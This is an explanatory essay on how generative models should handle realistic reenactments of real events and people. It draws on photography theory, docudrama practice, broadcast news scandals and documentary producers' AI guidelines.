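# How Generative Models Should Handle Realistic Reenactments of Real Events and People

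## What is a realistic reenactment, and what do generative models change?

A reenactment is a staged or generated depiction of a real event, or of something a real person did, made after the fact. Painters, theatre companies and film-makers have long produced them. Generative models, which turn a written description into an image or a video, can now make a scene that looks like camera footage of the event, although no camera was there. Developers have to decide whether a model asked for such a scene should make it, make it with a notice attached, make something different, or decline.

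If a history teacher wants a one-minute video of the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79, seen from a street in Pompeii, it will have to be a reenactment, because nobody filmed the eruption. *人工智能赋能中学历史教学的实践探索与反思* (吴, 2026), an article on AI in Chinese history classrooms, already recommends that teachers use AI-assisted panoramic video of the Long March, the Red Army's retreat across China in the 1930s. In the video, pupils watch soldiers in thin clothes pull comrades out of a bog.

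The teacher's clip will probably be photorealistic, meaning that an ordinary viewer would take it for camera footage. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) found that photorealism varies with the complexity of the scene, the flaws in the image, how long people look, and how much effort someone put into choosing prompts and picking the best results. Fidelity is a separate property that describes how closely a depiction matches what the evidence supports. When OpenAI introduced its video model Sora, it showed a clip labelled "Historical Footage" that looked like film but was a poor depiction of a California Gold Rush town. The broadcaster KQED noted that the town had no women, no children and no non-white people, and stood beside a brook free of mining pollution.

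Other terms depend on how people present the depiction. A reconstruction is a reenactment presented as an evidence-based account of what happened, as in news or documentary. DW's *Fact check* (2026) reports that archaeologists at Pompeii used AI to work out the appearance of a victim of the eruption from excavated findings, and presented the result as a scientific reconstruction. A docudrama is a scripted drama about real events and people, with invented scenes or dialogue. A deepfake is a realistic synthetic or altered image, video or recording that falsely shows real people, places or events as if authentic. Because that definition depends on presentation, a file can change category without being altered. A Long March video is a reenactment in the classroom, but if a stranger posts thirty seconds of it as newly discovered film from 1935, that clip is a deepfake.

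### Why a photograph counts as evidence

Viewers have a good reason to trust photographs, because the scene itself causes the picture. Light bounces off the scene, passes through a lens and changes a film or a sensor. The camera therefore records a man at the back of the crowd even if the photographer never noticed him, whereas a painter who never noticed him would leave him out.

In *Transparent Pictures*, the philosopher Kendall Walton (1984) concluded from this causal link that photographs are transparent. He held that a person looking at an old family photograph literally sees the dead relatives, much as an astronomer sees a planet through a telescope. Cohen and Meskin explain the reasoning in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*. If your ancestor had smiled instead of frowning, the photograph would look different, whatever anyone believed about the ancestor's expression. A good painted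 portrait might have changed too, but only because the painter saw the smile and decided to paint it. People also make the same mistakes with photographs as with their own eyes, such as taking a house for a barn. Someone working from a written description is more likely to confuse a house with a horse, because the words are alike.

Few philosophers accept the literal version. Seeing a cup normally gives you information about where it is in relation to you, and a photograph doesn't. Cohen and Meskin point out that if you carry a photograph of a cup across the room, the direction of the real cup changes but the image stays the same. Edwin Martin, to whom Walton replied in *Looking Again through Photographs*, observed that a foot causes its footprint just as mechanically, yet nobody sees the foot through the print. These are good objections to the claim about seeing, but they do little to weaken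 photographs as evidence, since a footprint is excellent evidence of a foot. A historian or a detective needs a photograph to depend causally on what it shows, whether or not looking at it counts as seeing the thing itself.

*Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Regina Rini, 2020) argues that recordings help keep people honest across a whole society. Most of what anyone knows comes from what other people tell them, which is fairly reliable because people who lie or bluff risk their reputations. Recordings add to that risk because they can expose a lie. President Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from June 1972 showed him ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. He resigned within weeks. Recordings also have an effect when nobody plays them, because a politician who knows that any phone in the room may be recording has a reason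 to speak carefully. Rini thinks this everyday deterrent matters more than dramatic exposures like Nixon's, and calls the support that recordings give to testimony an "epistemic backstop".

Rini worries less that people will believe fakes than that they will stop believing recordings. Once anyone can dismiss an embarrassing recording as a deepfake, a recording is only as credible as the person who produces it. The philosopher Don Fallis made a similar prediction in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), that when fakes are easy to make, video proves no more than a drawing does. Magnus (2023), in *Generative AI and photographic transparency*, thinks Rini conflates two questions. Common forgeries make it unwise to trust a picture on sight, but a genuine photograph is still produced by light from the scene, and an investigator who traces its history can recover its value as evidence.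 That seems right, and it softens the prediction, which Rini admits is speculative. Forgeries make the evidence in real photographs harder to use but don't destroy it, though this distinction may matter little to someone scrolling on a phone.

Magnus also applied Walton's test to a generated picture, which did better than one might expect. Asked for Abraham Lincoln in a funny hat, the image model Stable Diffusion produced a recognisable Lincoln with something like a pom-pom on the back of his head. The likeness came from the captioned images in the model's training data, which included real photographs, and not from Magnus's beliefs about Lincoln. If Lincoln had lost his nose as a boy, the nose in the generated picture would be different. But when Magnus typed "Ehbruham Lynkon", the model produced a man who did not look much like Lincoln. Cameras don't make that kind of mistake, and Magnus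 concludes that generated images are less transparent than photographs.

The gap is larger for reenactments, because the dependence Magnus found is on Lincoln's general appearance, not on anything he did on a particular day. If someone asks for Lincoln quarrelling with a general one afternoon in 1862, the face will still depend partly on Lincoln, but the quarrel will come from the prompt. The same prompt would give the same picture if the quarrel had gone differently or never happened. The teacher's eruption has the same weakness. Vesuvius affects the clip only through what people later dug up, wrote, painted and filmed, and DW notes that training data mix historical photographs with paintings, film scenes and video games. The media researcher Roland Meyer told DW that the results are above all "images of our expectations".

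### Four facts about a request

How much the missing causal link matters in a given request depends mostly on four facts: whether the event happened, whether photographs or recordings of it exist, whether the people in it are living, and how recent it is. A request to reenact the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 is among the easiest, because the eruption did happen, no photographs or recordings of it exist, everyone involved is dead, and nearly two thousand years have passed. Changing any one of these facts raises a different problem.

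Generative models can produce realistic images of events that never happened. No amount of research could make such an image accurate, because there is no real event for it to match. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) describes an online community that makes images of invented history, such as a "Great Cascadia Earthquake" of 2001, using models that can imitate the look of a period's photographs. The community's interest is artistic, but the paper warns that an autocratic government could use the technique to rewrite its own past.

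Generated scenes raise different problems depending on whether a real record of the event exists. One AI video takes Joe Rosenthal's 1945 photograph of the flag-raising on Iwo Jima and moves in on the men's faces. DW states that no authentic film of the moment exists, but the Marine cameraman Bill Genaust filmed it from close to where Rosenthal stood. The mistake shows how easily a real record can be overlooked while an invented one circulates. Meyer fears that generated images of the Nazi era could displace authentic documents in this way. Where there is no record, viewers have nothing to compare the generated scene with, and the historian Jürgen Zimmerer warned in the same article that each visualisation shuts out other equally possible interpretations. A fake of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster also imitates surveillance footage, which falsely implies that a camera was running.

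A realistic reenactment can injure a living person it depicts, who might lose a job or an election over it. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of synthetic images that people took or might take for evidence, lists fabricated photographs of Donald Trump's arrest among its cases. 吴 suggests AI video for a classroom debate about Wang Anshi, an eleventh-century Chinese minister, who can no longer be harmed in these ways. Neither can someone who died last year, but their children may see the video.

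Recency matters because people act on new images before anyone has checked them. Wu and colleagues also cite a fake explosion at the Pentagon and synthetic scenes of aircraft landing at a burning Beirut airport. A viewer who believed either might have sold shares or cancelled a flight. Tools meant to recreate historical scenes can also be used to fake current ones. In July 2026 Google added an image generator to Google Earth, its satellite-map service, and said the feature could "bring history to life", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Google Earth removes artificial intelligence image generation feature*. Henk van Ess, an expert in online research, used it to add a nonexistent nuclear reactor to a satellite image, which Combs (2026) reproduced in *Google 'rolls back' controversial Google Earth AI feature*. Other experts complained that such convincing fakes would complicate fact-checking,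 according to The Straits Times' *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026). Google withdrew the feature in less than a day, as Bonifacic (2026) noted in *Google rolls back the needless AI generation tools*.

A model often cannot determine these facts from the request alone. If its training ended before an event, it cannot tell last night's fire from an invented one unless it can search the news. But Wu and colleagues point out that search also lets a model place a real street sign in an incident that never happened, which makes the incident harder to doubt.

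### How generated scenes differ from film reenactments

Filmmakers have staged history for more than a century, and forgers altered photographs long before computers. Rini cites the retouchers who removed Stalin's disgraced comrades from official pictures. Generative models therefore differ from earlier methods partly in degree, and the largest difference is cost.

In 2016, a reporter accused Corey Lewandowski, Trump's campaign manager, of grabbing her arm. The campaign answered that none of the more than 100 cameras and reporters present had captured it, but journalists then found two videos, from different angles, that had. Rini argues that the videos were so persuasive because everybody assumed that nobody could fake matching footage overnight. Hollywood could produce convincing footage of unreal things, but it needed a great deal of time, money and talent. A second angle is now weaker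 evidence, at least for still pictures. Google's image model Nano Banana Pro accepts up to fourteen reference images and keeps five characters consistent, according to Wu and colleagues, so one person can make a set of pictures that seem to confirm each other.

A film also shows signs of its staging, such as closing credits and actors the audience knows from other roles. A generated scene can use the real person's face, and it has no set or costume to show that it was staged. It also has no production team. DW contrasts these videos with documentaries, whose directors and producers consciously decide how to portray the past. The teacher who typed one sentence chose the eruption, but the model filled in details that nobody chose, such as the number of bodies in the street and the expression on a mother's face. If one of those details is wrong or cruel, no director can explain why it is there.

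A feature film usually reaches its audience with its title attached, but a ten-second clip can lose its caption the first time someone reposts it, and DW reports that people often remove the watermarks. Even the original post can mislead viewers. In May 2018, the Flemish Socialist Party posted a deepfake of Trump urging Belgium to withdraw from environmental treaties. The party later said it had only wanted to provoke a conversation, but Rini recounts that some commenters appear to have taken the video as real.

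### Where a system can act

A developer can intervene at four points between the teacher's sentence and the finished file: the request, the model's response, the output and the marking of the file. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document for an image generator, describes an example. A language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policies, and if the request breaks them, the system issues a refusal, declining to produce the content. If the request goes through, a model can follow it as written or give a safe completion, an altered version that stays within policy, such as an anonymous official in place of a named politician. A second model, the monitor, then inspects the finished image and can block it before the user sees it, which can catch problems that the wording of the request did not reveal. Finally, OpenAI attaches provenance data, signed information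 about how the file was made, in a format called C2PA, and adds a hidden watermark called SynthID to the image itself. A developer can also add a label that people can see or hear. None of these measures can establish what the user will do with the file afterwards. They also depend on the developer running the model, and Wu and colleagues note that people can download some capable image models and run them on their own machines, where no hosted service can moderate their use.

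## How do docudramas justify inventing scenes about real people?

Film and television writers invented scenes about real people long before generative models existed, and audiences mostly accept the practice. Docudramas nearly always have to invent something because records seldom include what people said in private. Someone who asks a model for a scene of Lincoln quarrelling with a general wants the same kind of invention and could justify it the same way.

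### The usual liberties

The most common liberty docudramas take is inventing dialogue. In *The Queen* (2006), a film about the royal family in the week after Princess Diana's death, Elizabeth II tells Tony Blair that he is her tenth prime minister and that the first was Winston Churchill. The screenwriter, Peter Morgan, had no record of the meeting. In 2010, Blair's memoirs quoted the Queen using nearly the same words, and Morgan told a newspaper that he had invented the lines. Either Morgan had guessed closely what the Queen said, or Blair was remembering the film.

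Writers also merge several people into one. Ulana Khomyuk, a physicist in the HBO series *Chernobyl* (2019), is an invented character who stands for the dozens of scientists who worked on the disaster with the chemist Valery Legasov. Viewers learn this from on-screen text at the end of the last episode. Other docudramas move or compress events. *Hidden Figures* (2016), about Black women mathematicians at NASA, shows Dorothy Vaughan struggling to become a supervisor in the early 1960s, although she had become one in 1949.

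Some scenes are entirely invented. In *Frost/Nixon* (2008), also by Morgan, Nixon telephones the interviewer David Frost late at night, after drinking, before their last session. Nixon explains himself most fully in this scene, but the call never took place.

Writers have the most freedom in private scenes, where viewers are least likely to catch a mistake. A viewer can look up the date of Vaughan's promotion in a minute, but hardly anybody can check what the Queen said to Blair.

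### Why makers say it is justified, and what historians object to

One defence treats docudrama as a form of argument. In *Real Emotional Logic*, Lipkin argues that these films use melodrama, which plays on the viewer's emotions, to make a moral case about real events. Lipkin (2011) adds in *Docudrama Performs the Past* that re-creating a true story warrants a film's claims about how to remember the past. In argument theory, a warrant is what justifies moving from evidence to a conclusion. A docudrama gets its warrant by staying close to things the audience already knows to be true, such as a famous street, a speech or a piece of news film.

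In *JFK* (1991), Oliver Stone cut Abraham Zapruder's home movie of the Kennedy assassination together with staged shots, some of them in grainy black and white. Zapruder's film is good evidence that someone shot the president, but not for Stone's larger claim that officials plotted the killing. The staged shots looked as old and authentic as the real ones, and historians and journalists complained that viewers could not tell them apart. The same complaint applies to quieter films, because accurate costumes make an invented conversation more believable without adding any evidence that it happened.

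Derek Paget, a British scholar of television drama, puts more trust in the audience. In *No Other Way to Tell It* (1998) he argued that viewers have learned the conventions of the form, and can take a scene as drama while taking the events behind it as fact. His title refers to a related defence from journalists at Granada Television, that some stories could be told only through drama. In 1970 the producer Leslie Woodhead wanted to tell the story of Petro Grigorenko, a Soviet general whom the authorities had shut in a psychiatric hospital. No camera crew could get in, so Woodhead dramatised a diary that had been smuggled out. This kind of docudrama is probably the easiest to defend, because it draws on a document and shows events that could not be filmed.

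The audience's knowledge is too general to rely on. People who watch *The Queen* know that Helen Mirren is acting and that somebody wrote her lines, but they don't know which lines have a source. A former prime minister may have mistaken invented dialogue for what was really said in a conversation he was in, and students in experiments have absorbed errors from historical films even after a general warning.

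A third defence is that drama can convey truths that the records leave out. The historian Robert Rosenstone accepts inventions that agree with what historians otherwise know. His example is *Glory* (1989), a film about the 54th Massachusetts, a Black regiment in the American Civil War. In one scene, a quartermaster refuses to give the men shoes until their colonel forces him to. The scene is invented, but the army did treat Black soldiers worse than white ones, and a film has to show this through a specific incident rather than state it as a historian could.

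*Glory* also shows a drawback of such inventions. The film portrays most of the soldiers as former slaves, but the Civil War historian James McPherson pointed out that most men in the 54th had been free in the North. The change lets the regiment represent Black Union soldiers in general, but it displaces the men who actually served in it, including two sons of the abolitionist Frederick Douglass.

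Natalie Zemon Davis raised a different objection after advising on *The Return of Martin Guerre* (1982), a film about an impostor who took the place of a sixteenth-century French peasant. She admired the film but missed the "perhapses" that historians use when the evidence is thin, and wrote a book that put them back. A historian can say that the peasant's wife probably knew the man was not her husband, while a director can leave her feelings ambiguous but still has to decide what she said, what she wore and who was in the room.

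### The Crown and its disclaimer

What audiences understand became a public dispute in 2020 over *The Crown*, Morgan's Netflix series about Elizabeth II. In the fourth series, shortly before the IRA kills him, Lord Mountbatten writes a letter rebuking Prince Charles for pursuing a married woman. Morgan invented the letter, but said it reflected what he believed Mountbatten thought, based on his reading and on conversations with people who knew about the matter.

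Diana's brother, Earl Spencer, wanted each episode of *The Crown* to open with a statement that it was not true but drew on some real events. Oliver Dowden, then the UK's culture secretary, also asked for a notice at the beginning because he feared that viewers who had not lived through the 1980s would mistake fiction for fact. Netflix replied that it saw no need for a disclaimer and had no plans to add one, because its members understood the series to be fiction broadly based on history.

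The demand for a disclaimer on *The Crown* returned in October 2022, before the fifth series, which covered the 1990s. The actor Judi Dench wrote to *The Times* that the series was becoming more sensational as it approached the present. John Major, prime minister for most of that decade, said a scene in which Charles sounds him out about the Queen's abdication was nonsense. Netflix then described the series as a "fictional dramatisation" in the text accompanying the new trailer, but did not put a notice at the start of the episodes.

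Netflix was probably right that nearly everyone knew *The Crown* was a drama, but Dowden was worried about particular events. A "this is fiction" label before the episode, his proposed remedy, would not have helped much with those, because a viewer who read it still wouldn't know that the wedding was real and the letter was invented. The closing text in *Chernobyl* is more useful because it names the character the writers made up.

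### Reenacting testimony in The Thin Blue Line

Errol Morris found a way to film the "perhapses". His documentary *The Thin Blue Line* (1988) is about the murder of Robert Wood, a Dallas police officer, during a traffic stop in 1976. A jury had convicted Randall Dale Adams. The chief witness against him was David Harris, a sixteen-year-old who had been driving a stolen car, and several passers-by also said they had seen Adams at the wheel.

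Morris restaged the shooting to fit each account, changing details such as the driver's appearance. In one version Wood's partner stands behind the stopped car, as police procedure required, and in another she is still sitting in the patrol car. Viewers soon realise that the versions can't all be true and start to compare the witnesses. Morris has said that he meant the reenactments to illustrate what people claimed, not to show what really happened.

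At the end of the film, Harris comes close to admitting on tape that Adams was innocent. A Texas court overturned the conviction in 1989 and Adams went free. The evidence in his favour came from interviews and case records, while the reenactments helped audiences see where the testimony conflicted.

The method depends on viewers seeing the scenes together. One of Morris's versions, posted alone, would show a man shooting a police officer, with no sign that the witness might have been lying.

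### On This Day... 1776

*On This Day... 1776* is a docudrama series of short films about the American Revolution, made almost entirely from generated pictures. It was produced by Primordial Soup, an AI studio that the film director Darren Aronofsky founded in 2025, and TIME Studios distributes it on TIME's YouTube channel. According to CFJC Today's *Darren Aronofsky's AI Studio Creates Revolutionary War Series With Human Voice Actors* (2026), the first two episodes appeared on 29 January 2026. One shows George Washington's army raising a flag outside Boston on 1 January 1776, and the other shows Benjamin Franklin encouraging Thomas Paine to write *Common Sense*, the pamphlet that argued for independence.

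heise online's *AI Slop* reported that the visuals are entirely AI-generated, with tools from Google DeepMind and others, and that the episodes run three to five minutes. People did much of the remaining work. In its announcement, Primordial Soup listed a writers' room led by Lucas Sussman, artists who operated the AI tools, voice actors from the US screen actors' union, a score by the composer Jordan Dykstra, and a team that edited the episodes, mixed the sound and graded the colour. The software company Salesforce supported the production. Actors therefore performed the speeches, but no actor was filmed as Washington, and the models generated the gestures and facial expressions.

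The makers' case resembles the older defences. Primordial Soup said the series was grounded in historical records and showed the Revolution as a fragile experiment with an uncertain outcome. Ben Bitonti, the president of TIME Studios, said that AI let storytellers go places they couldn't before. TIME promised in an article that the world of the series would feel "vibrant, richly textured, and immediate". It added that some of this immediacy came from current headlines, and pointed to the line from *Common Sense* that in America the law is king. This fits Lipkin's account of docudrama as persuasion, since the writers chose scenes from 1776 to make a point about 2026.

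Bitonti's claim is the weakest of these. Woodhead could not film inside a Soviet hospital, but any production with enough money can film actors in wigs on a hillside. HBO did so for *John Adams* (2008), which The New Republic's *The Revolutionary Crappiness of Darren Aronofsky's On This Day … 1776* praised for its rotting teeth, sweaty wigs and bloody streets. The reviewer found it hard to imagine what AI had let Aronofsky's team do that they could not have done without it. Defector's *Darren Aronofsky's AI Videos Are A Fitting Tribute To America, I Guess* said the main purpose of using AI was to avoid the labour and expense of filming. Lower cost is a real benefit, especially for people with less money than Aronofsky, but it does not show that there was "no other way to tell it".

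Most reactions were hostile, though the Daily Dot found one admirer who thought the gap between this series and the usual AI content on X was "truly insane". Many complaints were about the craft. Reviewers saw lips that did not match the voices, heads that twitched and dialogue that rushed through the exposition. Inverse noticed that King George snatches a paper from an aide in a string of jump cuts, and blamed the limits of the technology. Better models will remove these faults, so the faults are of little help in deciding whether anyone should make such a series.

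Tangermann's *Darren Aronofsky's AI-Generated Show Contains Garbled Neural Gore* reports the historian Mateusz Fafinski's complaints that, in the trailer, the title page of *Common Sense* misspelled "America" as something like "Λamereedd" and the pamphlets were stained and spotted with age although they had just come off the press. The pamphlets probably looked old because surviving copies are 250 years old, so the photographs a model learns from mostly show aged paper. A props department can make the same mistake, but it has someone whose job is to ask how a new pamphlet looked.

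The faces may have a similar origin. The A.V. Club's *Darren Aronofsky, Google DeepMind, and Salesforce proudly present an AI-merican Revolution* says Franklin looks like Anthony Hopkins and King George like Jeffrey Jones, who played the emperor in *Amadeus*. It calls the faces "obviously stolen", which a resemblance can't prove. But nobody photographed Franklin, and many actors have been filmed in eighteenth-century dress, so a model might well produce faces like theirs.

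Defector also objected to the history in the episodes, which it said credit white settlers with founding the country and leave Indigenous and African people in the background. As Defector says, people told the story this way long before AI. This is a fair criticism of the writers as well as the models, because the writers chose whom each episode would follow.

Defector reported that after the first few episodes, the videos' titles changed from calendar dates to phrases that seemed designed for search engines, such as "John Adams Had To Turn Drunk Arguments Into a Revolution". The series also fell behind its weekly schedule. The tenth episode came out on 30 June, when a weekly series would have had more than twenty.

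In TIME's (2026) caption for the ninth, Washington needs a symbol and turns to the Philadelphia seamstress Betsy Ross for a flag. The caption also promised "brutal, human truth" in place of myth. This was an odd story to choose for that promise, because historians have found no proof that Ross sewed the first American flag, as 99% Invisible's *Flag Days* explains. The makers could easily have added a "perhaps".

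The tenth episode dropped realism altogether. TIME (2026) advertised a "bold anime style" fight between Thomas Jefferson and a bare-chested George III, with the ghost of the philosopher John Locke supporting Jefferson. Although this episode is much less faithful to the events of 1776 than the one about Washington's flag, it is much less likely to mislead viewers about them.

The studio kept raising money despite the bad reviews. Gonzalez (2026), in *Darren Aronofsky's AI-Driven Studio Primordial Soup Seeks $15 Million*, reported that in July 2026 it was seeking $15 million from investors and had already raised just over $11 million. That month *Young Washington*, a film with actors, became a modest hit. Pearl (2026), in *Darren Aronofsky's Company That Makes Very Bad AI Movies*, noted that the film's makers had used a great many AI effects and that hardly anyone had paid attention. Audiences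 may object less to generated images in a familiar kind of film, although many viewers of *Young Washington* presumably did not know the images were there.

### What is left when someone generates one clip

Docudramas rely on three conditions to justify inventing scenes about real people. The audience recognises the genre, named people are responsible for the work, and each scene belongs to a whole film or series. *On This Day... 1776* met most of these conditions, despite its faults. It had a title, a studio, a head writer and captions introducing the main characters, though Inverse could not find a credit for the voice actors. If someone asks a model for ten seconds of Elizabeth II shouting at Margaret Thatcher in a palace drawing room and posts the result, the clip may meet none of these conditions.

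Whether viewers recognise a scene as a dramatisation depends on when it is set. DW suggests asking whether anyone could have filmed the scene, and reports that most viewers understand that a video of ancient Rome is fake. Nobody could have filmed Washington on his hill either, but video cameras existed in the 1980s, so a viewer could mistake the quarrel at the palace for a leaked recording. A user could make that clip look more like a drama by adding swelling music and a sweeping camera movement, but asking for security-camera footage would make it look more like a real recording.

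It is also harder to hold someone responsible for a generated clip. Morgan could explain why he wrote Mountbatten's letter, and people who object to their portrayal can sue a production company, as some sued Netflix over *Baby Reindeer* and *When They See Us*. The user who typed the prompt can answer for the shouting but not for details the model added, and may have posted the clip anonymously. This is less of a problem when a teacher shows a clip to a class, because the pupils know who chose it and can ask what it is based on.

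A generated clip has no surrounding work, so it lacks closing text like that in *Chernobyl* and a second version of the quarrel to compare it with, as in *The Thin Blue Line*. People also post short clips of *The Crown*, but viewers may recognise Olivia Colman or Gillian Anderson in those, whereas a generated clip can use the real faces of the Queen and Thatcher.

A model could put some of this back into the clip. It could give the two women faces that are clearly not their own, or draw the scene as animation, and either choice would still be visible if someone reposted the clip without its caption. But viewers still couldn't tell from the clip whether the quarrel happened. Rosenstone's test, whether an invention agrees with what historians know, still works for a ten-second clip, but someone who knows the history has to apply it.

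## What rules do journalists and documentary makers follow for reconstructions?

Reconstructions in the news have to meet stricter standards than docudramas, because news viewers expect the pictures to show what happened, while docudrama viewers know the lines are scripted. Two failures at American television networks did much to shape the standards for news.

### Felix Bloch and the exploding truck

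In July 1989 ABC's *World News Tonight* reported that the US government suspected Felix Bloch, a senior diplomat, of spying for the Soviet Union. Viewers saw grainy pictures, resembling surveillance film, of a man who looked like Bloch handing over a briefcase. ABC had staged the pictures and failed to label them properly. Peter Jennings, the programme's anchor, gave the network's apology on air (Broadcasting, 1989).

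Besides lacking a label, ABC's pictures turned an ambiguous meeting into an obvious handover, and a label would not have made them more accurate. French counterintelligence officers had watched Bloch leave a shoulder bag with a Soviet agent after a dinner in Paris that May, but nobody knew what was in it. Bloch said it held stamps for a fellow collector, and the government never charged him with spying.

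In a survey of 1,250 adults that August, only 17% could identify Bloch, but 33% said they had seen the reenactment or heard about the controversy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Viewers Found to Confuse TV Entertainment With News*. Asked whether news programmes should use reenactments if they clearly labelled them, 49% were in favour and 44% against, and those under 30 were much more accepting than those over 50. NBC News announced that November that it would stop using re-creations.

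NBC had a worse scandal three years later, when *Dateline NBC* broadcast a report in November 1992 on General Motors pickup trucks, whose fuel tanks sat outside the frame. The report included a staged crash in which a truck caught fire. According to *NBC's Gaffe* in The Christian Science Monitor, NBC did not tell viewers that model rocket engines had been attached to the trucks to start a fire if the crash didn't.

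General Motors sued for defamation the following February. A day later, NBC apologised on air and announced that it would not use "unscientific demonstrations" in its hard news, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NBC Admits It Rigged Crash, Settles GM Suit*. NBC also paid General Motors $2 million for the cost of the carmaker's investigation, according to media lawyer James Goodale's *The Libel Suit That Never Was*. The president of NBC News resigned within weeks, and Pew Research Center's *NBC's Believability Burned* (1993) found that the public trusted the network's news less.

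The rocket engines may have made no difference to the fire. A report by law firms, which Goodale describes in *Communications and Media Law*, concluded that a broken headlamp had ignited the petrol. The trucks' safety was also a legitimate subject, since a jury had just awarded $105.2 million to the parents of a teenager who died in one. NBC had called the crash a "demonstration" on air, according to The Holmes Report's *GM fights back against explosive media coverage* (1993). But viewers could learn from that word only that the crash was staged, and they also needed to know about the rocket engines to judge what the fire proved. An "AI-generated" label on a reconstruction can likewise leave out details that viewers need, as can the disclaimer that Dowden wanted on *The Crown*.

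### What broadcasters and news agencies require

The BBC's 2019 Editorial Guidelines cover both faults in the Bloch simulation. A reconstruction in a factual programme should normally rest on a substantial and verifiable body of evidence. Viewers should also be able to recognise it as a reconstruction, from a label or from cues such as slow motion or a change in colour. News programmes should not normally stage current events, because this could confuse the audience.

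The choice between labels and cues depends on what viewers are used to. Tabitha Jackson recalled that when she worked at the BBC, programmes had to label every reenactment on screen, "until we got used to it". She was speaking on a panel of documentary specialists convened by anlen and Cizek in *Here's What Happened When We Prompted Sora With Taglines From Oscar-Winning Documentaries*. Most viewers now recognise a blurred figure walking in slow motion as a reconstruction. Photorealistic generated scenes have no such convention yet, so they probably need an on-screen label.

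The BBC's rules for generative AI are stricter for news than for other programmes. Staff must not use it for factual research or news stories, according to Broadcast's *Corporation AI leads lift the lid on soon-to-be-published guidance*. In other programmes, the BBC allows some uses with disclosure. For example, it would label footage in which contributors' faces had been swapped to keep them anonymous, according to the trade publication IBC. The BBC told the European Broadcasting Union that it would label AI wherever there was any risk of materially misleading the audience (EBU, 2025).

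That wording matches a rule made by Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator. Under *Section two* (2021) of its Broadcasting Code, factual programmes "must not materially mislead the audience". Another rule requires simulated news in dramas and documentaries to leave "no reasonable possibility" that viewers will take it for actual news. Neither rule bans a technique or requires a label. In an April 2023 note, *Synthetic media (including deepfakes) in broadcast programming*, Ofcom told broadcasters that its existing rules covered AI. A British broadcaster may therefore show a generated reconstruction, but is responsible for what viewers take it to be.

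Ofcom had already applied the rule to a computer-generated scene. In 2011 the ITV documentary *Exposure: Gaddafi and the IRA* showed a clip, labelled as IRA film, that came from a video game. ITV had meant to use genuine footage from a 1989 programme, but the director looked online for a fuller version and mistook the game for it, according to *Ofcom: ITV errors ‘significant breach of audience trust’*. A member of ITV's compliance team questioned the clip, but nobody compared it with the 1989 footage because the deadline was close.

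Ofcom accepted that this was human error and that the real incident had been public knowledge for years. Slugger O'Toole's *OFCOM finds against ITV’s computer game slip* (2012) reported that the regulator still found ITV in breach. A false picture of a true event can therefore break the rule, and so can a programme with no fake pictures. Advanced Television (2025) reported in October that Ofcom had found the BBC in breach over *Gaza: How to Survive a Warzone*, which had not told viewers that its young narrator's father was an official in the Hamas-run government.

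The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, already barred its journalists from staging or re-enacting events for the camera when Amanda Barrett, its vice-president for news standards, published guidance on generative AI in August 2023. Under that guidance, AP does not use generated photographs, video or audio unless the material is itself the subject of a story (Fortune, 2023). For example, AP could show a fake picture of an explosion in an article about the fake, with a caption identifying it, but could not generate a picture of a real explosion that its photographers had missed.

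AP has a good reason to be stricter than Ofcom. A broadcaster controls the narration, the captions and the scenes before and after a reconstruction, but AP sends its pictures to thousands of other outlets and can't control what they put around them. The developer of an image model similarly can't control how its images are presented, and it knows less than AP does about who its customers are.

### The Archival Producers Alliance guidelines

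Documentary makers have more freedom than news agencies, and some used that freedom before anyone had agreed on rules. Archival producers find, check and license the old photographs and film used in documentaries. In 2023 some of them noticed that colleagues were generating false historical footage and artefacts with little or no disclosure, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Archival Producers Alliance*. Rachel Antell, Stephanie Jenkins and Jennifer Petrucelli founded the Archival Producers Alliance that year. In an open letter, *New Documentary Filmmaker Group Calls for Industry to Establish AI Guidelines*, the alliance appealed to an implicit promise that whatever a documentary presents as authentic is authentic.

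The alliance published its guidelines on generative AI in September 2024. They are voluntary, but more than 50 industry organisations have endorsed them, according to Antell, Jenkins and Petrucelli in *Great documentaries reveal history's truth. Unregulated AI threatens to distort it*. They do not cover minor work such as retouching and restoration, which KQED distinguishes from changes that could mislead an audience.

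Producers who follow the guidelines first look for primary sources, meaning real records from the time. The Hollywood Reporter India's *As Documentary Producers Release Guidelines for Generative AI, a Multi-Year Initiative Begins* noted that the alliance pushes film-makers towards primary sources where they can use them. The alliance also accepts that there are good reasons to generate images, such as showing people whom the surviving record leaves out.

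If the producer does generate a scene, the next step is to make sure the production team doesn't mistake it for real footage. PBS's *Archival Producers Alliance Develops Guidelines for AI Use in Documentaries*, by the alliance's directors, recommends temporarily watermarking generated material during editing and keeping a cue sheet that records each element's prompt, software version, creation date, description and position in the film. These measures can help prevent mistakes like ITV's, because an editor who sees an unmarked clip months later may not remember where it came from.

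The third step is to tell the audience. The alliance strongly advises this but leaves the method to the film-maker, who might use a caption, a visible watermark, narration or a statement at the beginning. Producers should also check the legal position and consider the ethics of simulating real people. Producers Guild (2025) pointed out that generated material can affect a production's insurance and may require legal advice.

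The alliance asks producers to take as much care over accuracy as they would with a traditional re-creation. It also asks them to watch for stereotypes in the model's output, and for clumsy attempts to correct them, and to remember that models are trained on an incomplete record because most audiovisual archives have never been digitised.

The alliance has since added a companion, the *GenAI Best Practices Tool Kit*, with tips and resources for film-makers. Two alliance members have also written separate guidelines, according to Keogan, a journalist who covers documentaries.

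Much of the alliance's concern is about what happens after a film comes out. Another director may find a generated shot online and reuse it, mistaking it for archive film, as ITV's director did with video game footage. The cost of licensing real footage adds to this risk. Jenkins told the panel in *Documentary* magazine that generated clips could replace footage that is too expensive to license. A producer who did this would save money but make the real footage harder for the public to find.

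### Four documentaries

*Roadrunner* (2021), Morgan Neville's film about the late chef and broadcaster Anthony Bourdain, shows that disclosure can matter even when the words are genuine. Neville used a synthetic copy of Bourdain's voice to read a few sentences that Bourdain had written but never recorded. The film did not identify the synthetic audio. Neville told the *New Yorker* that "we can have a documentary-ethics panel about it later", and many viewers were angry when they found out.

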